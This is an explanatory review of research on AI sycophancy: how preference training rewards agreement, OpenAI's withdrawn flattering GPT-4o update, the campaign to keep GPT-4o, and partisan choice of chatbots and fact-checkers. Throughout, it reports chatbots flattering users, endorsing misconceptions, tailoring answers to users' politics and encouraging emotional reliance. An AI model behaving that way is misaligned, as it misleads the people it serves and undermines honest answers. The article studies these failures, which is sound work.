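# Do people prefer AI that agrees with them to AI that is accurate, and does tailored persuasion change what they believe?

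## What agreeable, accurate and tailored AI mean, and how preference is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from vast amounts of text. People ask them about politics, private quarrels and disputed facts, and the reply can depend on who is asking. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts or good advice warrant. Tailoring means changing a message to fit its recipient. Tailoring based on recorded traits such as age, party or personality is called microtargeting, and the message is usually political. Researchers study whether people prefer agreeable AI to accurate or balanced AI, and whether tailored persuasion changes their beliefs.

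A user might ask an AI whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. In April 2024, California raised the minimum at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimates that fast-food pay rose by about 7%. Dube's two main estimates of the effect on employment imply a loss of 0.3% or 1.3% of jobs. Across 32 versions of the analysis, some estimates show job losses and others show gains. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate a loss of about 3.5% after two years. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, gathered estimates from 88 studies of minimum wages in general. The median among the 72 studies in academic journals implies that lost jobs cancel about 13% of the potential gain in earnings. An accurate answer is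 therefore that job losses are usually small, and that economists still disagree about California.

An agreeable chatbot would tell users they are right whether they think the rise was harmless or destroyed jobs, citing Dube to the first group and Clemens to the second. A balanced answer sets out the main opposing sides without taking one. Here, it would give both estimates. It might also add the trade-offs from *The Effects on Employment and Family Income*, a 2019 analysis of a $15 federal minimum wage by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO): higher pay for many workers, joblessness for some, higher prices, and a 0.1% fall in total family income.

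Suppose the user owns a restaurant, votes Republican and opposes the rise. A tailored argument for it might focus on staff turnover, since Dube found that workers left their jobs much less often afterwards. This answer is closely tailored to the owner but contradicts their view.

### Agreement, accuracy and neutrality

Agreement depends on what the user thinks, accuracy on the facts, and neutrality on how an answer treats the sides of a dispute. Researchers often conflate them, and early tests of sycophancy tended to count any agreement as a fault, even when the user was right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore label each claim as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or impossible to verify before they judge the reply. They count agreement as a failure only when the claim called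 for correction, and they count an attack on a valid claim as a separate mistake.

The two agreeable answers about California are a harder case. Each cites a real estimate and may contain only true sentences, but misleads by leaving out the other estimate. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats such asymmetric coverage as one of five forms of political bias, and notes that bias can appear in framing and emphasis even when the individual facts are correct.

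Some questions, such as whether a state should accept some lost jobs in return for higher pay, have no accurate answer because the answer depends on how one weighs the two. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish asking whether climate change is occurring from asking whether one favours carbon taxes, and they apply their idea of neutrality only to the second type of question. They define the neutral answer as the one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping the two levels of approval close to equal. On a settled question of fact, that standard could reward a wrong answer, because people on both sides may like equal treatment of a claim that the evidence has refuted.

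Even on questions of value, there is no agreed way to be neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) lists ways to approximate neutrality, including refusing to answer, avoiding the point, laying out several reasonable views, and taking a side openly. OpenAI, however, counts refusing without good reason as a form of bias.

The definition of sycophancy is almost as unsettled. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts called sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. Most of them counted overt flattery, but they often did not count softened criticism. This confusion also affects test results. A benchmark that measures whether models back down in response to factual objections ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered,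 while a benchmark of personal advice ranked Gemini the least sycophantic.

Experimenters avoid part of this problem by building the behaviour they want to study. They instruct one version of a chatbot to support the user's view (validating), another to take no side (neutral) and sometimes a third to argue back (challenging). *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) keeps the instructions on tone and format identical across all three. Comparing the validating chatbot with the neutral one shows the effect of affirmation. If the validating chatbot is compared with the challenging one instead, any difference may come from the affirmation, the challenge or both.

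### How human-feedback training can reward agreement

A common method of training chatbots can unintentionally teach them to flatter users. A model first learns to predict text and then, usually, to imitate good example replies. In the next stage, human-feedback training, raters see two or more replies to the same prompt and mark the one they like better. Developers use many thousands of these marks to train a second model, the preference model, which scores any given reply by predicting how much people would like it. They then adjust the chatbot to produce more high-scoring replies. The score reflects accuracy only as far as the raters noticed and cared about it. If raters also enjoy seeing the user's opinion confirmed, the score will reflect that too.

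Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in data that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had used in training. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

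The same team tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the team picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts and the raters could not look anything up. It was lenient in one respect, because the raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who does may be easier to please with an endorsement.

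A mild taste among raters can become a strong habit in a model, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the mathematics. In an idealized version of training, each possible reply ends up with a probability that follows

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time, and raters who compare an endorsement with a correction choose the endorsement 62% of the time. In the standard statistical model of such choices, that preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. If all endorsements score alike and all corrections score alike, a β of 1 raises the rate of endorsement from 20% to 29%, and a β of 4 raises it to 65%. Had the raters leaned towards the correction, the same pressure would have pushed the rate down.

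Real preference models favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others. For each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting more strongly for high scores made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. A preference for agreement also need not be partisan. Raters who reward agreement with both liberal and conservative users teach the model to agree with either, although models trained on feedback from politically different audiences could in principle diverge.

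More recent data suggest that raters' preference for agreeable replies is weak and depends on the setting. In the Anthropic data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' replies, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, they were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreeable replies came from cases where the user was right. When the user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

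These results leave human feedback as one of several causes of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every model that had gone through later training. That later training includes imitating example replies as well as human feedback, so the finding does not establish that human feedback is the cause. Developers' decisions about how to weigh users' approval also matter, as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery suggests.

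### Selective exposure

Long before chatbots, news media researchers studied people's tendency to choose sources that agree with what they already believe. They call this selective exposure, and they call a source congenial when it matches the user's political views.

People do favor news that supports their opinions, but less strongly than talk of echo chambers suggests. A 2009 study by Garrett, a communication scholar at Ohio State University, tracked the choices of 727 readers of two partisan news sites. Readers were more likely to look at a story that supported their opinion and only marginally less likely to look at one that challenged it. Both effects were modest, and the aversion to challenge disappeared among readers who had decided to view a story. Readers of partisan sites might be expected to avoid opposing views more than most people do.

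In *Partisan Enclaves and Information Bazaars* (2022), Tyler, Grimmer and Iyengar found that Democrats and Republicans were willing to focus on the sources and events that favour their own side. They warned that growing demand for such news would weaken journalism that presents both sides.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Newspaper readers have to find a paper that shares their views, whereas a chatbot can start agreeing with a user after a single opinionated sentence. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave five early chatbots 333 opinions on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.6 to 6.2. Those models are now obsolete, but the experiment shows that people who don't seek out agreement may get it anyway.

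### Four ways to measure preference

Whether people prefer agreeable AI depends partly on how they are asked. The simplest method is to have them rate one answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real quarrel with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, then rate the quality of its replies, their trust in it and their willingness to use it again on scales from 1 to 7. Stray and colleagues used five-point scales and converted them to scores from 0 to 1. Ratings measure how people judge an answer when they have nothing to compare it with, which is how most people encounter a chatbot's answer. They do not measure which of two answers the same person would pick, or whether people who say they would use the chatbot again actually do.

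Asking people to choose between systems, or between two answers side by side, can reveal a slight but consistent preference that separate ratings would miss. It shows little about how strong that preference is, because weak and strong preferences each count as one vote. The instructions also matter. Anthropic's raters had to choose as if they had written the request themselves, while Arena voters compared replies on an open site for ranking models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that such differences explain part of the gap between datasets. If participants can see the systems' names, reputation also influences their choices.

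A choice on a questionnaire has no consequences for the participant, whereas an incentivized choice affects their pay or what happens to them next, for example because they must go on to work with the chatbot they picked. Payment can also depend on being right. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asked 249 experts to forecast its results and offered those who went on to the final part a chance of a $100 gift card if their prediction was close enough to the truth. In studies of chatbot choice, a reward for accuracy helps to separate trust from enjoyment. Someone who still picks the agreeable chatbot when mistakes cost money either believes it is more accurate or values agreement above the reward. However, the reward may also lead people to choose a careful chatbot that they would never use at home.

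Observing real use avoids this problem because nobody stages the choice. PsyPost's *How partisans change their news habits when the headlines look bad* describes a study that used nine months of browsing histories from 2,462 US adults to examine whether people drop the news or retreat to friendly outlets when their own party is in trouble. Such records show what people did but seldom why. Someone may put up with a chatbot's politics because it is free or good at writing code. Political conversations may also be too rare to show in overall figures. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias, and attributed this partly to how seldom users ask politically slanted questions.

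Studies report differences in percentage points, as percentages, or in points on a rating scale. If 40% of one group and 50% of another choose the agreeable chatbot, the gap is 10 percentage points. It is also a 25% increase, because 10 is a quarter of 40, and the larger number makes the same result sound more dramatic. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people rated how much they were in the right on the 1–7 scale after the live chats. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points higher, which was 25% above the other group's average.

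To compare effects measured on different scales, researchers divide them by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose people rate their support for a higher minimum wage from 0 to 100, with an SD of 20. A conversation that moves the average by 4 points then has an effect of 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* converts people's choices in 30 tasks into SDs so that they can be compared. However, the same shift counts as a larger effect in a group whose members think more alike. The SD in such a group might be 10, which would make the 4-point shift 0.4 SD.

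## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users objected that the new version flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update reached far more people than any laboratory experiment could. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether that August, some users campaigned to have it back. This seems to conflict with the April complaints, because users were now objecting to the loss of an agreeable model.

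### How users' clicks entered training

OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the withdrawal, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several training changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

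OpenAI trains its models on several signals, such as whether replies are correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like them. The change in the April update that bears most directly on user preferences added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI considers these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But they can also favour agreement, and the company believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

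A small shift in weights can be enough to make training push the model towards flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If approval counts half as much as the primary signal, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.95 to 0.90. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.3 to 1.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gave no weights in either post.

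Clicks from users may also reward agreement more than hired raters' judgements do, because a ChatGPT user who asks about their own business plan or quarrel has a stake in the answer. OpenAI had also seen cases in which a user's stored memory made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experienced staff talk to the model, and gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. In that test, OpenAI compares two versions by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, users' choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

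In April the automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their main concern was a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

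The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery because it counted thumbs-up clicks as a sign of success, and training had already pushed the model to earn more of them. A model that had learned to earn clicks through flattery would therefore pass. Side-by-side choices and usage were more independent checks, but a pleasant reply could do well on those too.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Complaints included a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, whose writer objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and said that the model called users brilliant, visionary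 and sometimes even divine.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities, reasoning that one default could not suit everyone.

The episode is good evidence that training on short-term approval can make a chatbot sycophantic, and that ordinary product testing can miss it. It is much weaker evidence that people like flattery. Users in the A/B test received all the changes at once, so they may have liked the fresher information and put up with the praise. OpenAI also did not publish how much more they liked the new version. The complaints are hard to count too, and some may have been about flattery too crude to be believed, so they may not show how people feel about subtler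 agreement. People may also enjoy flattery at first and tire of it with repetition. That would fit OpenAI's admission that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, but neither post has data to test this.

### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using that score as a training signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test where the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying users. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates. Users would be much likelier to notice a fall from 10% of replies to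 3% than a fall from 1% to 0.3%, though both are 70% reductions.

Some users hated the change. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reports that they complained about GPT-5's writing, and that a few grieved for GPT-4o as a friend and confidant. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, and described its "warmth and understanding". OpenAI had removed the menu for choosing a model, so nobody could stay with GPT-4o.

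In response to criticism, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, six months after bringing it back. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work, such as brainstorming for creative projects, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It had since given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, but the campaign to keep it resumed anyway.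 In the days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model for themselves.

### Warmth, familiarity or agreement

The campaign does not clearly show that users wanted sycophancy, even though GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. They wanted back a different version of GPT-4o from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and GPT-5 differed from that version in much more than agreeableness. GPT-5 wrote differently, and ChatGPT now passed each question to a faster or slower model automatically. Users had also had 451 days to get used to GPT-4o as the default.

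Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6–14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but they were not clearly more likely to express grief or attachment. Part of the anger, then, was about users having the decision made for them, which could have happened with a model of any temperament.

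For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages that used the hashtag up to March 2026. An AI model sorted them by the reasons they gave. About 40% of the posts with interpretable text gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal, and each of these posts could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
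|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of conversation or quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No adequate substitute | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

None of these categories covers agreement alone. Someone who valued GPT-4o because it "understood" them might have meant that it grasped what they were asking, that it was kind, or that it took their side. People may not know which of these they valued, and few would write publicly that they missed being flattered. The posts also come from a small and committed group. Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each, and Lai's from only 381.

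Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an AI judge score 2,100 replies. Average empathy was 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference easily explained by chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional (9.28 against 9.70, where higher is safer). The researchers conclude that users mistook this change in caution for a loss of empathy.

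That conclusion goes further than the test allows. Keeman and Keeman used the models through OpenAI's developer interface and told them to be warm, whereas the campaigners were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The judge was the researchers' own product, and it did not score agreement. All the averages were close to 9, which may have left little room for the scores to reflect a difference that users could feel. The result makes it less likely that GPT-4o was simply more empathetic, but it cannot show whether users missed its familiar manner or its readiness to side with them.

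The usage figure is the best evidence against a widespread attachment to GPT-4o, but it is weaker than it looks because OpenAI's 0.1% appears to be a share of all users. Only paying subscribers could open the menu of models at the time of the announcement, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If 5% of users had been able to choose, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025 would be 500,000 people.

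Choosing GPT-4o also did not guarantee getting it. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. According to Wu, this became one of the campaign's grievances. The switching may have driven away people who valued GPT-4o for emotional support. Others may have moved because the newer models had become warmer, or stayed with the default out of habit. So the figure shows that few people sought out GPT-4o by January 2026, but it does not show that the rest preferred a chatbot that disagreed with them more.

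A better test would give each participant one of four chatbots, using only people new to chatbots, who have no existing favourite. Each chatbot would be either warm or plain in tone, and would tend either to endorse mistaken claims or to correct them. If people returned to the warm chatbot that corrected them as often as to the warm one that agreed with them, the affection for GPT-4o would be easier to explain by its warm tone than by its sycophancy.

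### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI's published safety tests have since shifted towards emotional dependence. In October 2025 the company introduced a test for replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) includes this test but has no section on sycophancy. The test uses long conversations with simulated users designed to provoke bad replies. It found 96.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies acceptable, compared with 99.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant, a decline that OpenAI judged not statistically significant. Readers looking for sycophancy results have to rely on outside researchers, one group of whom compared 102 models.

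In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026), OpenAI described a method that could have helped in April 2025. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the last reply from each and have the unreleased model write a new one. An AI grader then checks the new replies for misbehaviour. Because the conversations are an ordinary sample of real use, they cover situations that nobody thought to write a test for.

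The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not sycophancy. The closest were encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. After release, GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, up from 12.6 for GPT-5.2, and reinforced such beliefs in 5.2, up from 3.5. The simulation had forecast only 10.6 for emotional reliance, a third of the true rate. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used the simulation method to forecast that unacceptable replies on mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from about 0.03% of replies to 0.02%.

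These are rates of serious failures, so they reveal little about everyday sycophancy. A chatbot can praise a weak essay or a bad investment without encouraging dependence or feeding a delusion. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method could measure any behaviour, so the company could add a grader for sycophancy. But the simulation produces only one new reply per conversation, and no user responds to it. OpenAI could have used it to count the April model's flattering replies before release, but not to find out how people would feel about them after a week.

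## Do Democrats and Republicans choose different AI systems?

The campaign to keep GPT-4o was about one company's models, but people can also choose between companies, and some AI systems have political reputations in the United States. Elon Musk, for instance, has promoted Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, as "anti-woke". If Republicans turn to Grok and Democrats to a rival, selective exposure could begin with the choice of chatbot.

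### How far choices differ by party

Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Political identity drives choice of large language models*. They had 1,884 US participants judge answers from four AI systems and later choose a system for a task that paid them for accurate answers. The researchers randomly showed participants either the systems' real names or neutral labels, and also varied whether political or general-knowledge questions came first.

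Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these results and uses them in a simulation of competing AI systems.

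In a market with only two systems, one favoured by each party, a gap of 10.3 points would mean that about 55% of partisans chose their own side's system and 45% chose the other. A gap of 19.9 points would mean about 60% and 40%, so party matters, but many people would still use the system that the other party favours.

The partisan gap remained when participants were paid for accuracy, but the experiment does not show that payment made people more partisan. Everyone made the paid choice later, after seeing more of the systems' answers, and the researchers did not randomly vary who was paid.

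In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) found a much larger gap when they offered a starker choice. They built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and was told to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Both had to cite a fact-checking source such as Snopes where possible. The researchers did not call either bot liberal or conservative, but they listed examples of the outlets each would use, including The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones for the left-leaning bot and Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax for the right-leaning one.

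In one of their two studies, 293 people picked a bot and used it to check eight political headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, compared with 75.4% of moderates and 35.8% of conservatives. The 53-point gap between liberals and conservatives is more than twice the largest gap in the experiment by Heseltine and colleagues.

The studies' different designs probably explain much of the difference in their results. Heseltine and colleagues offered commercial systems that differ in many ways besides politics. In the fact-checking study by He and colleagues, the lists of outlets made politics the most visible difference between the bots. Participants in that study also received a flat $4, so choosing a poor fact-checker did not reduce their pay.

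The study also didn't include a neutral bot. A moderate who wanted one had to choose a slanted one, and may have picked the left-leaning bot because The Guardian seemed more reliable than Breitbart. A liberal who would have preferred a bot based on Reuters also counts as having chosen the left-leaning bot. The study therefore shows that most people prefer a bot that uses their own side's outlets to one that uses the other side's, but not that they prefer it to a neutral bot.

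### What the fact-checkers did to people's trust

These participants gave up little accuracy by choosing a bot that matched their politics. Across the two studies, the left-leaning bot correctly labelled 90–91% of false headlines and 88–91% of true ones, compared with 85–91% and 80–86% for the right-leaning bot. At the midpoints of these ranges, the right-leaning bot correctly labelled about one fewer headline in every 20. The menu described the bots by their outlets and gave no accuracy rates, so the studies cannot show how much accuracy people would knowingly give up for a political match.

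In the other study, 412 people used both bots in random order, with four headlines for each. In both studies, participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale, questioned the bot about it, then rated their trust again. The bot had to begin its reply with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable.

| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, both bots assigned | Average change in trust, bot chosen |
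|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True headline, bot said unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, bot said unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People believed the bots' verdicts whether the verdicts were right or wrong. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when a bot correctly called one true. Participants were harder to convince that a false headline was true, perhaps because they already recognized some of the false ones. The figures for wrong and unverifiable verdicts come from far fewer cases, and some of the changes after an unverifiable verdict could be due to chance.

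Politics influenced which bot people chose much more than which bot they believed. Among participants who used both bots, a congenial bot raised trust in true headlines slightly more than an opposing one. In randomly drawn pairs of trust changes, one from each type of bot, the congenial bot's change would be larger 11 percentage points more often than it was smaller, a difference He and colleagues call negligible. Feeling politically closer to the bot made no difference to how much it lowered people's trust in false headlines.

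How politically distant the bot seemed to readers did matter for true headlines that were good news for the other party. For these, trust rose less when readers saw the bot as distant from them than when they saw it as moderately distant. Seeing it as close had no clear advantage over either. Readers judged the distance themselves, so the pattern may partly reflect differences between the people who saw the bot as distant and those who didn't.

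These results are reassuring only because both bots were usually right, so a liberal and a conservative who chose different bots mostly received the same verdicts. If each bot had made errors that favoured its own side, and the two users had believed their bots just as readily, their beliefs would have diverged.

One small sign of such a split appeared even when the bots were right. In the study where people chose their bot, conservatives and liberals began with similar trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After the bot gave a correct verdict, conservatives trusted those headlines somewhat less than liberals did. He and colleagues did not report this gap when everyone used both bots. But the two studies had different participants, so the choice of bot may not have caused the gap.

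### What people use outside experiments

On X, Musk's social network, users can tag an AI account in a reply to ask whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind to Grok and to the account of Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and for Perplexity it was the other way round. Because both bots were on the same site, the political mix of X's users cannot by itself explain the difference.

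Still, requests on X are an unusual kind of choice because they are usually public, so the person may want to embarrass whoever wrote the post rather than learn whether it is true. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* notes that some requests are jokes.

The answer people got could depend on which bot they asked. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post on X, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other called it false. Neither was clearly the better fact-checker. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. Versions of Grok tested through its developer interface did better than the bot on X, and both companies have since released newer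 models.

Campaign professionals seem to divide in a similar way. In a survey described in *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, Claude was more popular with Democrats and ChatGPT with Republicans, while almost all Grok users were Republicans. But Republicans used AI to create content such as images and video at roughly twice the rate of Democrats, so some may have picked a tool for its features.

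In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans said they used AI at least weekly, but Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that the difference disappeared after they adjusted for education, industry and occupation. Nobody has made a similar adjustment to the figures for campaign professionals, and differences in education or work could also explain part of the gap on X.

The systems that divide the parties most are not the most widely used. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 44% of US adults said they had ever used ChatGPT and 24% Gemini, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. Grok's share is small enough that most Republicans would not be using it even if all its users were Republicans.

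### Political fit, brand, habit and quality

Democrats and Republicans can choose different AI systems even if nobody is looking for political agreement. A Republican might choose Grok because its answers match their views, but also because they admire Musk, already use X, or think Grok gives better answers.

Reputation clearly has some effect of its own. In an experiment with 1,592 US participants, Renault and colleagues showed people fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, with or without the model's name. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in similar studies. Knowing that a fact-check came from Grok made Democrats and Republicans respond to it differently, but knowing that it came from Perplexity did not.

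In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) varied what participants read about ChatGPT instead of hiding its name. Each of the 2,144 participants discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. Those who had first read that it was biased against their party changed their minds less. Both experiments measured belief rather than choice, but if a name or a warning can change how much people believe an AI, it can probably also change which one they choose.

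Grok's reputation is also more conservative than many of its answers. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues asked Americans to judge the political slant of the major models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that they rated Grok's answers to contentious questions the most left-wing. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a later test in which Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though it still often gave only left-leaning arguments. In the same test, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, yet Republican campaign professionals favour ChatGPT.

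A chatbot's politics can depend on the user, so Republicans who choose Grok are not necessarily fooled by its brand. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok accommodates users' politics even on contentious topics, such as gun control, where they have revealed no view. A Republican who has told Grok about their politics may get answers they find agreeable, even if people who haven't told it theirs would rate it as left-wing.

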